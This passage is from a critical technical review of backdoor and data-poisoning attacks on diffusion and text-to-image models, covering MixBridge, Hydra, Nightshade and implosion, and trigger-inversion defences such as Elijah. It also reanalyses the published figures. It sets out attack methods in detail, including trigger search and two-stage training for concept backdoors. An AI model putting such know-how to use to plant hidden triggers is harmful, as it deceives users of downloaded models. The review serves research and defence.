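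F is a ResNet50, an image-recognition network that turns the photograph into a list of features. W and b are learned, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The router first trains separately for 15,000 batches. The whole mixture then trains for 1,000 batches, with an equal share of pairs from each task. Qin and colleagues can also add a loss that evens out the router's weights, so that they don't reveal which experts carry the backdoors.

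Without that loss, the router gives nearly all the weight to the expert trained for the current task, so the model behaves almost like four separate models with a switch between them. The router has an advantage over a single I2SB network because its input is x_1, the photograph before any noise. The weights it assigns to the experts therefore stay the same at every step, even when the trigger has faded from x_t.

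### Super-resolution on CelebA

In the main experiment, Qin and colleagues shrank CelebA portraits from 128 × 128 pixels to 32 × 32 and trained the models to restore the original size. Each trigger was a 32 × 32 patch that covered a sixteenth of the 128 × 128 input. One backdoor produced the face of one celebrity, another pornographic photographs and the third pornographic anime drawings. An attack counted as successful if CLIP's vectors for the output and the target picture had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

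With all three backdoors, the single network had an FID of 161.35 on clean inputs and an ASR of 60.91%. MixBridge had an FID of 71.84 and an ASR of 96.45%. The baseline, one I2SB network with no backdoor, had an FID of 72.59. On these figures, MixBridge carries three working backdoors without reducing image quality on clean inputs.

For models with one or two backdoors, Qin and colleagues' summary averages the ASR over all three backdoors, including those the model does not contain, as the detailed results in their appendix show. This explains why the summary reports an ASR of only about 33% for every MixBridge model with one backdoor. A single network with only the celebrity backdoor, for instance, has a reported ASR of 32.77%, which is the average of 98.31%, 0% and 0%.

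The next table averages only over the backdoors that each model contains, and over all the combinations Qin and colleagues tested:

| Backdoors in the model | Single network: FID | ASR | MixBridge: FID | ASR | MixBridge, even weights: FID | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.59 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 134.4 | 95.4% | 41.6 | 99.4% | 65.1 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 153.8 | 84.4% | 62.2 | 93.5% | 80.6 | 98.8% |
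| 3 | 161.35 | 60.91% | 71.84 | 96.45% | 85.88 | 96.98% |

In the corrected figures, the success rate of backdoors in the single network falls from 95.4% to 60.91% as their number grows. In the published averages, success appears to roughly double between one backdoor and two. The corrected figures are better evidence that backdoors interfere with each other than anything Qin and colleagues draw from their own table.

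The quality of clean images, by contrast, fell mostly with the first backdoor, which raised the single network's FID by about 62 points. The second and third together added another 27.

These results also contradict a literal reading of the theorem with equal weights. The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) measures in decibels how closely a restored picture matches the original, and higher is better. The clean baseline scored 27.55, and a single network with the celebrity backdoor scored 25.64. An even blend of the restored face and the attacker's picture would have scored about 17 at most, judging by the pixel distance between the clean model's outputs and the attacker's pictures, so the network's restorations were nowhere near halfway to the target. The backdoor also succeeded 98.31% of the time, a rate that an even blend would be very unlikely to reach.

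The ASR of 60.91% for the single network with three backdoors depends heavily on the threshold of 0.7, because the average similarity to the target was 0.73 for the celebrity, 0.73 for the photographs and 0.69 for the drawings. The network's pixel error against the targets was 0.0305, compared with 0.3671 for a clean model and 0.0117 for MixBridge. Many of the outputs counted as failures were therefore probably poor copies of the target that a person might well have recognised.

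At least one entry in the detailed results must be wrong. For a MixBridge model without the anime backdoor, the average similarity to the anime drawings is 0.7008, but the ASR is 0%. An ASR of 0% means that no output exceeded 0.7, so the average couldn't either. The error doesn't affect the table above, because that model had no anime backdoor, but it is a reason to trust the other results less.

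### The baseline and the cost of even weights

MixBridge's clean images got worse with each added backdoor, even though each backdoor had its own expert. With one backdoor, its FID was 41.6, far better than the clean baseline's 72.59. With three, it was 71.84, only slightly better than the baseline.

Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement over the baseline to the mixture's greater capacity, but their router weights make this unlikely. In the models with one backdoor, the router gave more than 99.9% of the weight to one expert. If it did the same for clean photographs, as they describe, a single network the size of the baseline produced almost all of the output.

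Extra training is a simpler explanation. The clean expert trains alone and then again during the merging stage, and the baseline may have had room to improve. Extra training would also explain why the advantage shrinks as backdoors are added, because the merging stage always lasts 1,000 batches and the share of clean pairs falls from a half with one backdoor to a quarter with three. The paper does not report a clean I2SB network with the same extra training, so matching a baseline of 72.59 doesn't show that the backdoors leave performance unharmed.

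Evening out the router's weights made the clean images worse for every number of backdoors tested. The FID rose by about 23 with one backdoor and 14 with three. With three backdoors, the ASR was also half a point higher. Qin and colleagues suggest that the loss used to even out the weights makes training concentrate more on the backdoors.

That half-point is too small to interpret. A separate test of trigger sizes includes the same 32 × 32 patch with the same three backdoors, so it should reproduce the main results:

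| Three backdoors, 32 × 32 triggers | FID, main results | FID, trigger-size test | ASR, main results | ASR, trigger-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 161.35 | 174.57 | 60.91% | 64.77% |
| MixBridge | 71.84 | 74.67 | 96.45% | 98.53% |
| MixBridge, even weights | 85.88 | 92.00 | 96.98% | 98.73% |

The success rates differ by about two to four points between the two sets of results, and one FID differs by more than 13. MixBridge's lead over the single network is much larger than these discrepancies, unlike most of the differences between versions of MixBridge. The exception is the worse FID with even weights, which appears in both sets.

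### Inpainting on ImageNet

A second experiment used ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels. The models had to fill in irregular gaps covering 20% to 30% of each picture. The backdoors were the same three, and the table again averages only over those in each model:

| Backdoors in the model | Single network: FID | ASR | MixBridge: FID | ASR | MixBridge, even weights: FID | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
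| 0 | 14.13 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 24.0 | 96.7% | 14.7 | 99.8% | 16.8 | 100% |
| 2 | 29.0 | 96.3% | 18.3 | 99.6% | 17.6 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 29.62 | 89.88% | 18.73 | 98.97% | 18.26 | 99.31% |

The backdoors interfered with each other much less here. A single network held three backdoors with an average success rate of 89.88%, and with two backdoors it did about as well as with one. For the pornographic photographs, the success rate was still 98.41% with all three backdoors. One network can evidently hold different kinds of backdoors, though the quality of its clean images drops somewhat.

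MixBridge still did better on both counts. Qin and colleagues call its inpainting comparable to the clean baseline's, but with three backdoors its FID was about a third higher (worse). Evenly distributed weights raised FID by about two points with one backdoor and did not measurably raise it with two or three.

The single network may have done so much better on ImageNet than on CelebA partly because it was larger. The ImageNet network has 552.8 million parameters and had already trained on ImageNet before the attack. The CelebA network has 105.2 million, and the appendix mentions no earlier training for it. This would fit the view that interference comes mainly from limited capacity or training. But the ImageNet experiment also used larger pictures and an easier clean task, since most of each photograph was intact, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the cause.

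### Separate experts or simply a bigger model

MixBridge differs from the single network in several ways at once:

- It has four experts, so 421 million parameters instead of 105 million on CelebA, and 2.2 billion instead of 553 million on ImageNet.
- Each expert trains on 640,000 pairs from its own task before the merging stage begins. The paper gives no training length for the single network. If it had trained for the same 2,500 batches, it would have processed only 160,000 pairs per task.
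- The experts learn separately, which is the explanation that Qin and colleagues favour.
- The router reads the original photograph, while the single network has only x_t.

The experiments don't isolate these factors, so they can't show that using separate experts is responsible. One useful control would be a single network with four times as many parameters and the same total training. Another would keep the small network but give it x_1 as an additional input. If either matched MixBridge, separate experts would be unnecessary.

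If confusion between tasks causes the interference, larger trigger patches should reduce it by making the tasks easier to distinguish. In the trigger-size test on the single network with three backdoors, the success rate rose from 62.02% with 16 × 16 patches to 82.23% with 80 × 80 patches, while the FID stayed between 174 and 179. Confusion may therefore explain some of the failed attacks, but it doesn't explain the poor clean images.

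*GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence, using a protection method that works like a backdoor in reverse. It trains a bridge model to work normally only if the input carries a secret signature. Any other input produces a warning image, so a stolen copy is useless without the signatures. One network has to learn two opposite behaviours for nearly identical inputs, which is very close to what a single network can't do well according to MixBridge's theorem.

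The models rarely mixed up the two behaviours. Across four bridge models on CelebA super-resolution and deblurring, at most 0.06% of unsigned inputs produced a normal output, and at most 0.25% of signed inputs produced the warning. For I2SB on super-resolution, the FID was 28.25 with protection and 22.05 without. An earlier version of the method used a fixed patch of noise in one corner as the signature and had an FID of 25.61. That patch is the closest counterpart to a MixBridge trigger, and it did far less damage than a single backdoor did to the single network in the MixBridge experiments.

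The protection degraded other bridge models more. The largest increase was from 13.42 to 28.64, with a model called DDBM-VE. So teaching one network two behaviours does make it perform worse, but how much worse depends on the model, and the difference can be small. Qin and colleagues used a single warning image, which is easier to learn than ten target pictures, and they did not test more than two behaviours. Their results are a good reason to doubt that strong interference is unavoidable with one backdoor, but they don't show what happens with several.

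### Poison rates and a visible structure

Qin and colleagues also varied the poison rate in a two-expert model with only the celebrity backdoor. Increasing the rate from 10% to 50% raised the backdoor's success rate from 98.30% to 99.94% and the FID from 43.40 to 43.96. Only a rate of 90% seriously harmed clean images, raising the FID to 109.77. They conclude that the attack works even at an "extremely low" poison rate.

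This claim doesn't apply to an attacker who can only plant data. In MixBridge's first stage, the backdoor expert trains only on poisoned pairs, whatever their share of the dataset. At the standard training length, it processes 640,000 of them, about three times as many as BadDiffusion needed to implant its backdoor in a very different model. If a victim trained one network on a dataset with 10% poisoned pairs, that network would train mostly on clean pairs.

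The attacker also has to persuade users to accept an unusual model. BadDiffusion's weights work with the standard network and sampler, but a MixBridge download contains four complete networks and a router. Anyone who expected an ordinary I2SB model would notice the extra files and code. Running all four experts at every step also takes roughly four times as much computation. Mixtures of experts have legitimate uses, so the structure alone doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, and an attacker could advertise the design as an improvement.

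A careful user could look for the backdoors by checking each expert separately. Qin and colleagues did this with clean photographs on the version without even weights, and the outputs of the three backdoor experts still contained features of the attacker's pictures. The version with even weights did not show these visible traces, although it still had the four networks and the router. Qin and colleagues also argue that defences designed for noise inputs may not transfer to bridge models.

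## Hydra: hundreds of concept backdoors from successive attackers

In MixBridge, a single attacker chooses all the backdoors and trains them together. Hydra is designed for text-to-image checkpoints to which several attackers add backdoors in turn, without knowing what the others did. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how an attacker can keep such backdoors working when many accumulate in one model.

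Their backdoors are concept-specific. Each one replaces a single concept in the prompt, and only if the trigger is there too:

(source concept c_s + trigger t) → target concept c_t

In one example, "a photo of sunglass" produces a picture of sunglasses, while "a photo of [T] sunglass" produces a sandwich, where [T] is the trigger word. The trigger should have no effect in prompts about anything else. Each attacker has full access to the weights and fine-tunes them on poisoned images and captions, but does not change the architecture.

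### Nightshade and the collapse of whole models

The idea that many small changes can ruin a model comes from research on data poisoning. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) attack concepts without a trigger. The attacker posts images online that teach a model to associate "dog" with cats, and waits for a developer to collect them as training data. A model trained on these images may produce a cat for any prompt that asks for a dog. They propose the method as a way for artists and companies to discourage developers from using images without permission.

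A few samples are enough because each concept makes up very little of the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of nouns each appear in less than 0.04% of captions. When Shan and colleagues updated existing models with 100,000 new images, the attack succeeded more than 84% of the time with 200 poisoned samples for a concept.

Two of these attacks can coexist. In one model, Shan and colleagues turned "dog" into a cat and "fantasy art" into impressionism, and a prompt with both terms produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style. Larger numbers of attacks had a very different effect. The next table shows what happened to SDXL when they poisoned randomly chosen nouns with 100 samples each:

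| Poisoned concepts | CLIP score with the prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise instead of a model | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 500 poisoned concepts, the model scored almost as badly as random noise. It also failed on prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" and "seashell".

Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) call this collapse *implosion* in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They start with an attack on a single word. Most training images with "bird" in the caption show birds, but the attacker adds some that have the visual features of a chandelier, so the model learns to associate the word with both. With 200 such samples among 20,000, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a chandelier when asked for a bird. Poisoning "fish" in the same way did not damage the model's images of birds.

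They then poisoned up to 500 common nouns at once, with 40 samples each, in a training set of 50,000. The table shows the results for wrongly captioned images. An image counted as accurate if its CLIP score with its own prompt was above a threshold that 90% of the clean model's images passed.

| Poisoned concepts | Share of training data poisoned | Accuracy, unpoisoned concepts | Accuracy, poisoned concepts |
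|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | – |
| 100 | 8% | 65.6% | 63.8% |
| 250 | 20% | 43.5% | 42.7% |
| 500 | 40% | 34.0% | 37.4% |

Accuracy fell about equally for both groups, so the model had not simply swapped some concepts for others. Ding and colleagues also found that for most images from imploded models, the attention maps for individual words had turned into scattered noise.

### A measure of difficulty that mostly counts bad captions

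To explain implosion, Ding and colleagues define the *alignment difficulty* of a training set with N images x_i and captions y_i:

AD = (α/N) · Σ_i D(x_i, y_i) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σ_{i,k} | D_img(x_i, x_k) − D_txt(y_i, y_k) |

The first term is the average distance between an image and its own caption. The second compares pairs of samples and is large when similar images have dissimilar captions or dissimilar images have similar captions. All distances come from CLIP and are scaled to between 0 and 1. α is 0.8.

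They conjecture that a model can learn the associations in its data as long as AD stays below some limit, though they can't say what the limit is. Above it, the model gives each caption a weighted average of the images associated with it, which may not resemble anything.

AD rose with the number of poisoned concepts, from 0.441 for clean data to 0.592 with 500. Almost all of the change came from the first term, which rose by about 0.47 times the share of poisoned samples at every level, while the second term fell slightly. For wrongly captioned images, AD therefore measures little besides how many captions are wrong. The number of poisoned concepts and the share of poisoned data rose together in these experiments, so the results don't show which caused the collapse.

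Their theorem that AD can increase with the number of poisoned concepts has the same limitation. It fixes the number of poisoned samples per concept, so the total amount of poison increases too.

AD also misses some of the damage. Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with correctly captioned images, slightly altered so that the image model's features for them resembled those of another concept. Poisoning 100 concepts this way reduced overall accuracy from 90% to 72.6%, but AD was 0.446, barely above the clean value, evidently because CLIP didn't detect most of the alteration.

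Finally, the analysis covers only fine-tuning a clean model on poisoned data. Ding and colleagues leave fine-tuning an already poisoned model to future work, but every Hydra attacker except the first starts from such a model.

### Why a trigger should reduce the conflict

Wang and colleagues borrow the term implosion for what happens when many backdoors accumulate. But a backdoor does not contradict the clean data the way Nightshade does. Suppose one attacker uses trigger A to turn birds into chandeliers, and another uses trigger B to turn them into teapots. "Bird", "A bird" and "B bird" are three different captions, each with one correct answer. A network could learn all three if the text encoder gives them clearly different vectors. Otherwise, it has the same problem as models trained with VillanDiffusion's weaker caption triggers, which produced the target about equally often for clean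 and triggered captions.

The equations that Wang and colleagues use to describe implosion leave the trigger out:

L_align = E[ 1 − cos( E_T(c_s), E_I(y_p) ) ]

A′ = A + Σ_k λ_k · ∇_A L_align(c_s^(k), y_p^(k))

E_T and E_I are the text and image encoders, y_p is a poisoned image, A is the cross-attention in the denoising network, and k runs over the poisoned pairs. The first equation pulls the bare source concept towards the attacker's image, which describes Nightshade better than a backdoor. It also depends only on the two encoders, so its gradient with respect to A is zero and the second equation leaves A unchanged. The equations are useful only as an informal picture of how incompatible training signals add up and the attention for different concepts starts to overlap.

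Hydra is designed more directly around the need to keep captions apart. It chooses triggers that interfere as little as possible with other concepts, then trains the encoder to separate triggered captions from clean ones.

### Four terms for scoring a trigger

Hydra looks for its triggers among rare words from LAION captions, since these have little established meaning for the model. Let E(p) be the text encoder's vector for a clean prompt p. A candidate trigger t turns p into p_trig, and p_target is the same prompt with the target concept in place of the source. The score is

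s(t) = λ_align · S_align − λ_dev · S_dev − λ_conc · S_conc − λ_inter · S_inter

where the λs are weights and the four terms measure the following:

- **Alignment:** how similar E(p_trig) is to E(p_target). A good trigger already moves "sunglass" some way towards "sandwich".
- **Deviation:** how far E(p_trig) is from E(p). This penalises words that disturb the whole prompt.
- **Concentration:** how similar the vectors of different triggered prompts are to one another. If they all ended up in the same place, the rest of the prompt would be lost.
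- **Interference:** how much the trigger changes prompts about concepts that the attacker has not assigned to it.

The first two terms conflict, because a prompt can't approach the target without leaving its original position. Together they favour a word that moves the prompt towards the target and not much in any other direction. The third term penalises triggers that make all prompts alike. Struppek and colleagues counted this effect as success, and their z-score was highest when it occurred. It suits an attacker who wants to discard the user's prompt, but not one who wants to change a single concept in it.

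A genetic algorithm runs the search. It keeps the highest-scoring words, combines and alters the spellings of others, and replaces each result with the nearest real word on the list. TooBad also started from a pattern that already pushed the clean model towards the target, but it did so for noise triggers.

The search takes a set of concept pairs and returns one trigger, but Wang and colleagues do not say whether an attacker runs it once for all of their pairs or separately for each pair. A model with 500 concept backdoors might therefore contain 500 triggers or only eight, one for each attacker. If there are only eight, the source concept would have to determine which target appears.

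The interference term also requires examples of concept pairs outside the attacker's own set. If these come from the pool that all the attackers share, the search protects the other attackers' backdoors, but attackers who don't coordinate would not know about those backdoors. They could use arbitrary concepts instead, though this might protect the other backdoors less.

### Training the encoder, then the whole system

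The first training stage changes only the text encoder. Wang and colleagues attach a small classifier to z_i, the encoder's vector for a whole prompt:

p(y_i | z_i) = softmax( W · LN(z_i) + b )

L_cls = −(1/N) · Σ_i log p(y_i | z_i)

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector, and W and b are learned. With K backdoors there are K + 1 classes, one for each backdoor and one for clean prompts. To classify the prompts correctly, the encoder must map "[T] sunglass" to a vector that is easy to distinguish from those of "sunglass" and other triggered prompts.

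The classifier only separates prompts and doesn't determine what they mean. For that, Hydra uses a contrastive loss like the one used to train CLIP:

L_clip = ½ · [ CE( softmax(H_txt · H_imgᵀ), I ) + CE( softmax(H_img · H_txtᵀ), I ) ]

H_txt and H_img hold the normalised vectors of a batch of captions and their images, CE is the cross-entropy, and the identity matrix I marks the correct matches. The loss pulls each caption towards its own image and away from the others in the batch. A clean caption therefore stays near the picture it describes, while "[T] sunglass" moves towards pictures of sandwiches. The total for this stage is

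L_A = λ_cls · L_cls + λ_clip · L_clip

In the second stage, the attacker trains the encoder and the denoising network together with the ordinary diffusion loss, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, H)‖², where H holds the encoder's vectors for the prompt and t is again the step number. The classifier is no longer needed. The behaviour comes from three kinds of training sample:

| Sample | Example of a caption | Image |
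|---|---|---|
| Clean | a photo of sunglass | sunglasses |
| Poisoned | a photo of [T] sunglass | a sandwich |
| Trigger-clean | a photo of [T] dog | a dog |

The third kind teaches the model that the trigger has no effect without its source concept. Wang and colleagues write this aim as

‖ f_θ(x, p) − f_θ(x, p ⊕ t) ‖² ≈ 0

for an unrelated prompt p, where f_θ is the model's output and p ⊕ t is the prompt with the trigger added. They don't minimise this difference directly. The model gets the same image with and without the trigger in the caption, and the ordinary loss does the rest.

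Guo and colleagues' TrojanEdit was meant to require a trigger in both the picture and the instruction, but its published procedure included no samples with only one of the two. Hydra covers both incomplete cases, since its clean samples can contain the source concept without the trigger, and its trigger-clean samples contain the trigger without the source concept.

### Eight attackers and up to 500 pairs

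Wang and colleagues assembled 500 pairs of source and target concepts from LAION captions for the benchmark. The smaller tests use the first 50, 150 or 250 pairs. Eight attackers split the pairs, so each has about six in the smallest test and 62 or 63 in the largest. They attack one after another using the same method, each starting from the model the previous one produced.

The next table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts from LAION. A person judged whether triggered images showed the target (ASR) and whether images from clean prompts showed what the prompt described (clean accuracy).

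| Attack | ASR, 50 pairs | ASR, 500 pairs | Clean accuracy, 50 pairs | Clean accuracy, 500 pairs | FID, 50 → 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 100% | 18.7 |
| EvilEdit | 78.3% | 25.8% | 60.1% | 22.4% | 40.1 → 80.92 |
| Rickrolling | 74.2% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% | 21.43 → 22.47 |
| BAGM | 67.5% | 58.6% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 21.13 → 21.57 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 20.74 → 23.19 |
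| Nightshade | 81.8% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 59.1% | 22.13 → 21.57 |
| Hydra | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 18.9 → 20.11 |

On these figures, Hydra performs far better than the other attacks, and 500 pairs barely affect it. EvilEdit is the only one whose backdoors and ordinary images both collapse, probably because each edit it makes to the cross-attention matrices also slightly changes the output for related prompts, and hundreds of these changes add up.

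The results for the other methods mostly don't fit the idea that backdoors steadily destroy one another. Rickrolling's success rate dropped to 60.3% at 150 pairs but was 66.3% at 250. Nightshade's success rate rose slightly, while its clean accuracy fell. FIDs also stayed below 24 for every method except EvilEdit, well short of the implosion that Shan and colleagues measured.

The benchmark also varies the number of pairs but not the number of attackers, which is eight in every test, so it can't show what adding more attackers would do. The published success rates are averages over the eight, which could hide a difference between the first attacker, whose backdoors seven others have trained over, and the last. Hydra's average of 97.5% at 500 pairs limits how large that difference can be, because even if seven attackers had a perfect success rate, the eighth would need 80% to produce that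 average. Rickrolling's average of 62.7% could conceal much larger differences.

Wang and colleagues also tested Hydra with 50 pairs on two newer models. The success rate was 96.6% on SDXL and 94.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and clean accuracy was about 96% on both. The preprint gives no results for the other attacks on these models for comparison.

### How far to trust the numbers

The benchmark comes from the preprint that introduced Hydra, and the same researchers adapted and ran all the competing attacks. Human annotators judged 100 randomly chosen images per model, with one annotator per image. If 98 out of 100 triggered images show the target, the true rate could plausibly be from 93% to 99%, so Hydra's small decline between 50 and 500 pairs could be due to chance. At 500 pairs, 100 images also cover at most a fifth of the backdoors.

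But sampling error can't explain the gap between Hydra and the rest. An automatic test with CLIP gave similar success rates. Hydra's fell from 96.2% to 95.1%, Rickrolling's from 73.6% to 62.2%, and EvilEdit's from 75.2% to 19.3%.

The automatic test also has a problem. Wang and colleagues write that an image passes if its CLIP score is above the 25th percentile for clean images. About 75% of a clean model's images should therefore pass, but the published figure is 95.9%. Ding and colleagues set their threshold at the 10th percentile, and their clean model scored 90%, as expected. Calculating a new threshold from each model's own images wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because every model would then score about 75%, however damaged it was. The experiments must have used a different threshold from the one described.

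Some of the results for the competing attacks also look wrong. Wang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with prompts from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and from ImageNet. All of EvilEdit's results are identical on the three datasets, to the second decimal of the FID. EvilEdit uses no training data, so the three models could well have been the same, but the test prompts and reference images were different, and even the clean model's scores changed between datasets. Somebody probably copied one set of results into all three places.

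VillanDiffusion's success rate was never above 2%. Its caption attack was designed to reproduce one fixed picture, whereas this benchmark requires a different target concept for every pair. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they adapted it. Because VillanDiffusion failed equally at 50 pairs and at 500, its results can't show whether the backdoors interfere with one another. The method most likely doesn't suit the task.

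Nightshade's results are even harder to interpret because the attack has no trigger. If it taught the model that "sunglass" means a sandwich, clean prompts for sunglasses would fail whenever the attack succeeded. But with 50 pairs, it had an ASR of 81.8% and a clean accuracy of 83.2%. Either the clean prompts were about other concepts or Wang and colleagues added a trigger, and they don't say which.

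The FID for Nightshade also stayed flat, while Shan and colleagues saw it triple with 500 poisoned concepts. They used a different model and may have used a different number of poisoned samples, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the discrepancy makes the benchmark weak evidence about how Nightshade normally behaves.

On ImageNet, Hydra's clean accuracy rose with the number of backdoors, from 62.5% with 50 pairs to 70.6%, 81.3% and then 91.6% with 500, although interference should have lowered it. The preprint does not explain the increase. Larger tests may have included more clean training samples, which would help the model with ImageNet's captions. At 50 pairs, Hydra's clean accuracy was lower than that of Rickrolling (64.2%), BAGM (67.0%) and Nightshade (72.0%), so the claim that Hydra consistently offers the best balance does not hold there.

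### Which parts of Hydra matter

To find out how much each part contributes, Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen triggers with random ones, the two-stage training with ordinary fine-tuning, or both. They used 50 pairs and prompts from LAION:

| Trigger | Training | ASR, human | ASR, CLIP | Clean accuracy, human | Clean accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary | 76.1% | 75.8% | 74.0% | 41.7% |
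| Chosen by search | ordinary | 85.0% | 91.7% | 82.7% | 81.7% |
| Random | two-stage | 92.5% | 81.7% | 45.3% | 25.0% |
| Chosen by search | two-stage | 98.8% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 93.9% |

The trigger search and the two-stage training depend on each other. With random triggers, two-stage training strengthened the backdoors but made clean accuracy much worse than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is surprising, because the trigger-clean samples are supposed to limit the side effects of any trigger. With triggers from the search, the same training improved both backdoor strength and clean accuracy.

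The four values in the first row are the same as those the main benchmark gives for Nightshade with 50 pairs on COCO, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Perhaps the benchmark's "Nightshade" was really ordinary fine-tuning with a random trigger, which would explain how it could have a high success rate and a high clean accuracy at once. Even then, the dataset would be wrong in one of the two places. The other three rows don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that the choice of trigger matters a great deal with the two-stage training.

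The experiment doesn't measure the separate effects of the classifier, the contrastive loss and the trigger-clean samples, or of each of the four scoring terms. It also doesn't measure the rate of false activations. Wang and colleagues show pictures in which a wrong trigger has no effect and in which different triggers turn the same source concept into different targets. But 500 pairs with 500 separate triggers would have almost 250,000 wrong combinations of trigger and source concept, and a few pictures can't establish that nearly all of them are harmless.

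A test of the trigger's position gives some further insight into how the backdoor works:

| Position of the trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | 97.2% | 93.1% |
| Just before the source concept | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Just after the source concept | 97.8% | 85.3% |
| End of the prompt | 88.7% | 90.1% |

Clean accuracy was higher when the trigger came before the source concept than when it came after, possibly because CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right. The vector for each word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so a trigger can change the vector for "sunglass" only if it comes before that word. If the trigger comes after, the denoising network receives the same vector for "sunglass" whether it should draw sunglasses or a sandwich, and has to distinguish the two cases using the rest of the prompt.

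### Five other attacks afterwards

In the main benchmark, all eight attackers use the same method, which real attackers who don't coordinate are unlikely to do. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which six different attacks altered one model in turn. They divided 50 concept pairs among them, so each had eight or nine. The table shows how Hydra's backdoors performed at the end, depending on when Hydra came in the sequence:

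| Hydra's position | Later attacks | ASR, human | ASR, CLIP | Clean accuracy, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra only | none | 98.8% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| First | Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit, BAGM, Nightshade | 89.2% | 85.1% | 91.3% |
| Fourth | BAGM, Nightshade | 93.4% | 91.1% | 96.3% |
| Last | none | 97.9% | 95.4% | 97.6% |

Hydra's backdoors weakened as more attacks followed, but most survived all five. The first row is an imperfect baseline because it repeats the main benchmark's result for 50 pairs, while the other rows cover only eight or nine. With so few pairs, losing one backdoor completely would lower the success rate by 11 to 13 points. The drop of 9.6 points could therefore mean that one backdoor almost disappeared or that all of them became slightly less reliable. The averages don't show which happened, though the difference would matter to an attacker.

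Clean accuracy in this test covers only prompts about Hydra's own source concepts. The 91.3% shows that the model could still draw those few concepts, but it is little evidence of how well the model worked in general. The later attacks also targeted different concept pairs. Wang and colleagues do not report a test in which a later attacker deliberately reuses Hydra's source concepts or triggers, which might do more harm.

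Ordinary fine-tuning after the attack weakened Hydra's backdoors only gradually, and two existing detectors did poorly against them on LAION and COCO.

### Interference in Hydra and in MixBridge

Both groups think backdoors interfere with each other because one network is trained on incompatible objectives, but they disagree about how. According to MixBridge's theorem, a single network learns a geometric mean of its tasks. Wang and colleagues describe competing gradients and overlapping attention. They build on Ding and colleagues, who expect averaging only once the data become too difficult for the model.

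MixBridge's remedy is to give every backdoor its own network, with a router to choose between them. Hydra keeps one text encoder and one denoising network, and makes the triggered prompts easier to distinguish. If its results are even roughly right, a single model can hold hundreds of concept backdoors, and separate networks are unnecessary for this kind of attack. That would be hard to reconcile with a literal reading of MixBridge's theorem. It fits better with the simpler view that a network blends two answers when the input doesn't make clear which one to produce. Hydra's ablation also supports this view, since with two-stage training the search for better triggers raised clean accuracy from 45.3% to 98.3%.

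The comparison has limits. In MixBridge, a patch in a photograph makes the model produce an unrelated picture, while Hydra's backdoors swap one familiar concept for another. Stable Diffusion can already draw both sunglasses and sandwiches, so Hydra only has to redirect the prompt. MixBridge's single network, trained on CelebA, had to learn the target pictures as well as the triggers.

Backdoors in Hydra's setting can also fail through forgetting, even when they don't conflict. MixBridge trains on all of its tasks together in the final stage, so every update accounts for all of them. Hydra's attackers train in turn, and a later attacker has no examples of the earlier backdoors. Neural networks tend to lose behaviour they are no longer trained on, even when the new task is compatible with the old one. Rickrolling's utility loss, for example, protects captions without triggers but not a previous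 attacker's trigger. When Struppek and colleagues trained 32 backdoors into one encoder at the same time, all of them still worked, whereas in the sequential benchmark Rickrolling succeeded only 74.2% of the time with 50 pairs.

The two experiments used different targets and measures, so they only weakly suggest that forgetting plays a part. A direct test would have one attacker train all 500 pairs together and compare the result with that of eight attackers working in turn. If the backdoors worked much better when trained together, forgetting would be the main problem, but if they worked equally badly, the main problem would be conflict between them.

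## Detecting and removing backdoors when their number is unknown

A user who downloads a checkpoint doesn't know whether it contains no backdoor, one backdoor or several hundred. Some defences search the model for triggers and try to remove them by training, while others leave the model unchanged and check or rewrite each input. Except for one test on Hydra, the tests described here cover one attack at a time, so the effect of more backdoors on each defence mostly has to be inferred from its design.

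### Searching for a trigger in the starting noise

The main defence against noise triggers is *trigger inversion*, which recovers the trigger from the model's behaviour. Lin and colleagues describe Elijah as searching for a pattern that, when added to the starting noise, shifts the network's output throughout sampling. The defender uses the result to judge whether the model is backdoored and, if so, trains it until the recovered pattern no longer has this effect, while preserving normal generation.

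BadDiffusion's equations give an idea of what such a search can look for. At step 1,000, an ideal clean network would treat its whole input as noise, so adding a pattern τ to the input should shift its noise estimate by about τ. A BadDiffusion network adds only about half of its trigger to the estimate at this step. The defender can average the output over many noise samples ε and adjust τ until

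E_ε[ ε_θ(ε + τ, T) ] ≈ ½ · τ

for some τ other than zero. If the target is one fixed picture, there is also an easy check: noise with the recovered pattern should produce nearly the same picture every time.

The BackdoorDM benchmark measured Elijah's repairs on CIFAR-10 models with a cartoon cat as the target. Adding the published changes to the original scores gives these results:

| Attack | MSE against the cat, before | After Elijah | FID, before | After Elijah |
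|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18.21 | 18.57 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13.50 | 15.03 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | 19.71 | 31.36 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.19 | 18.93 |

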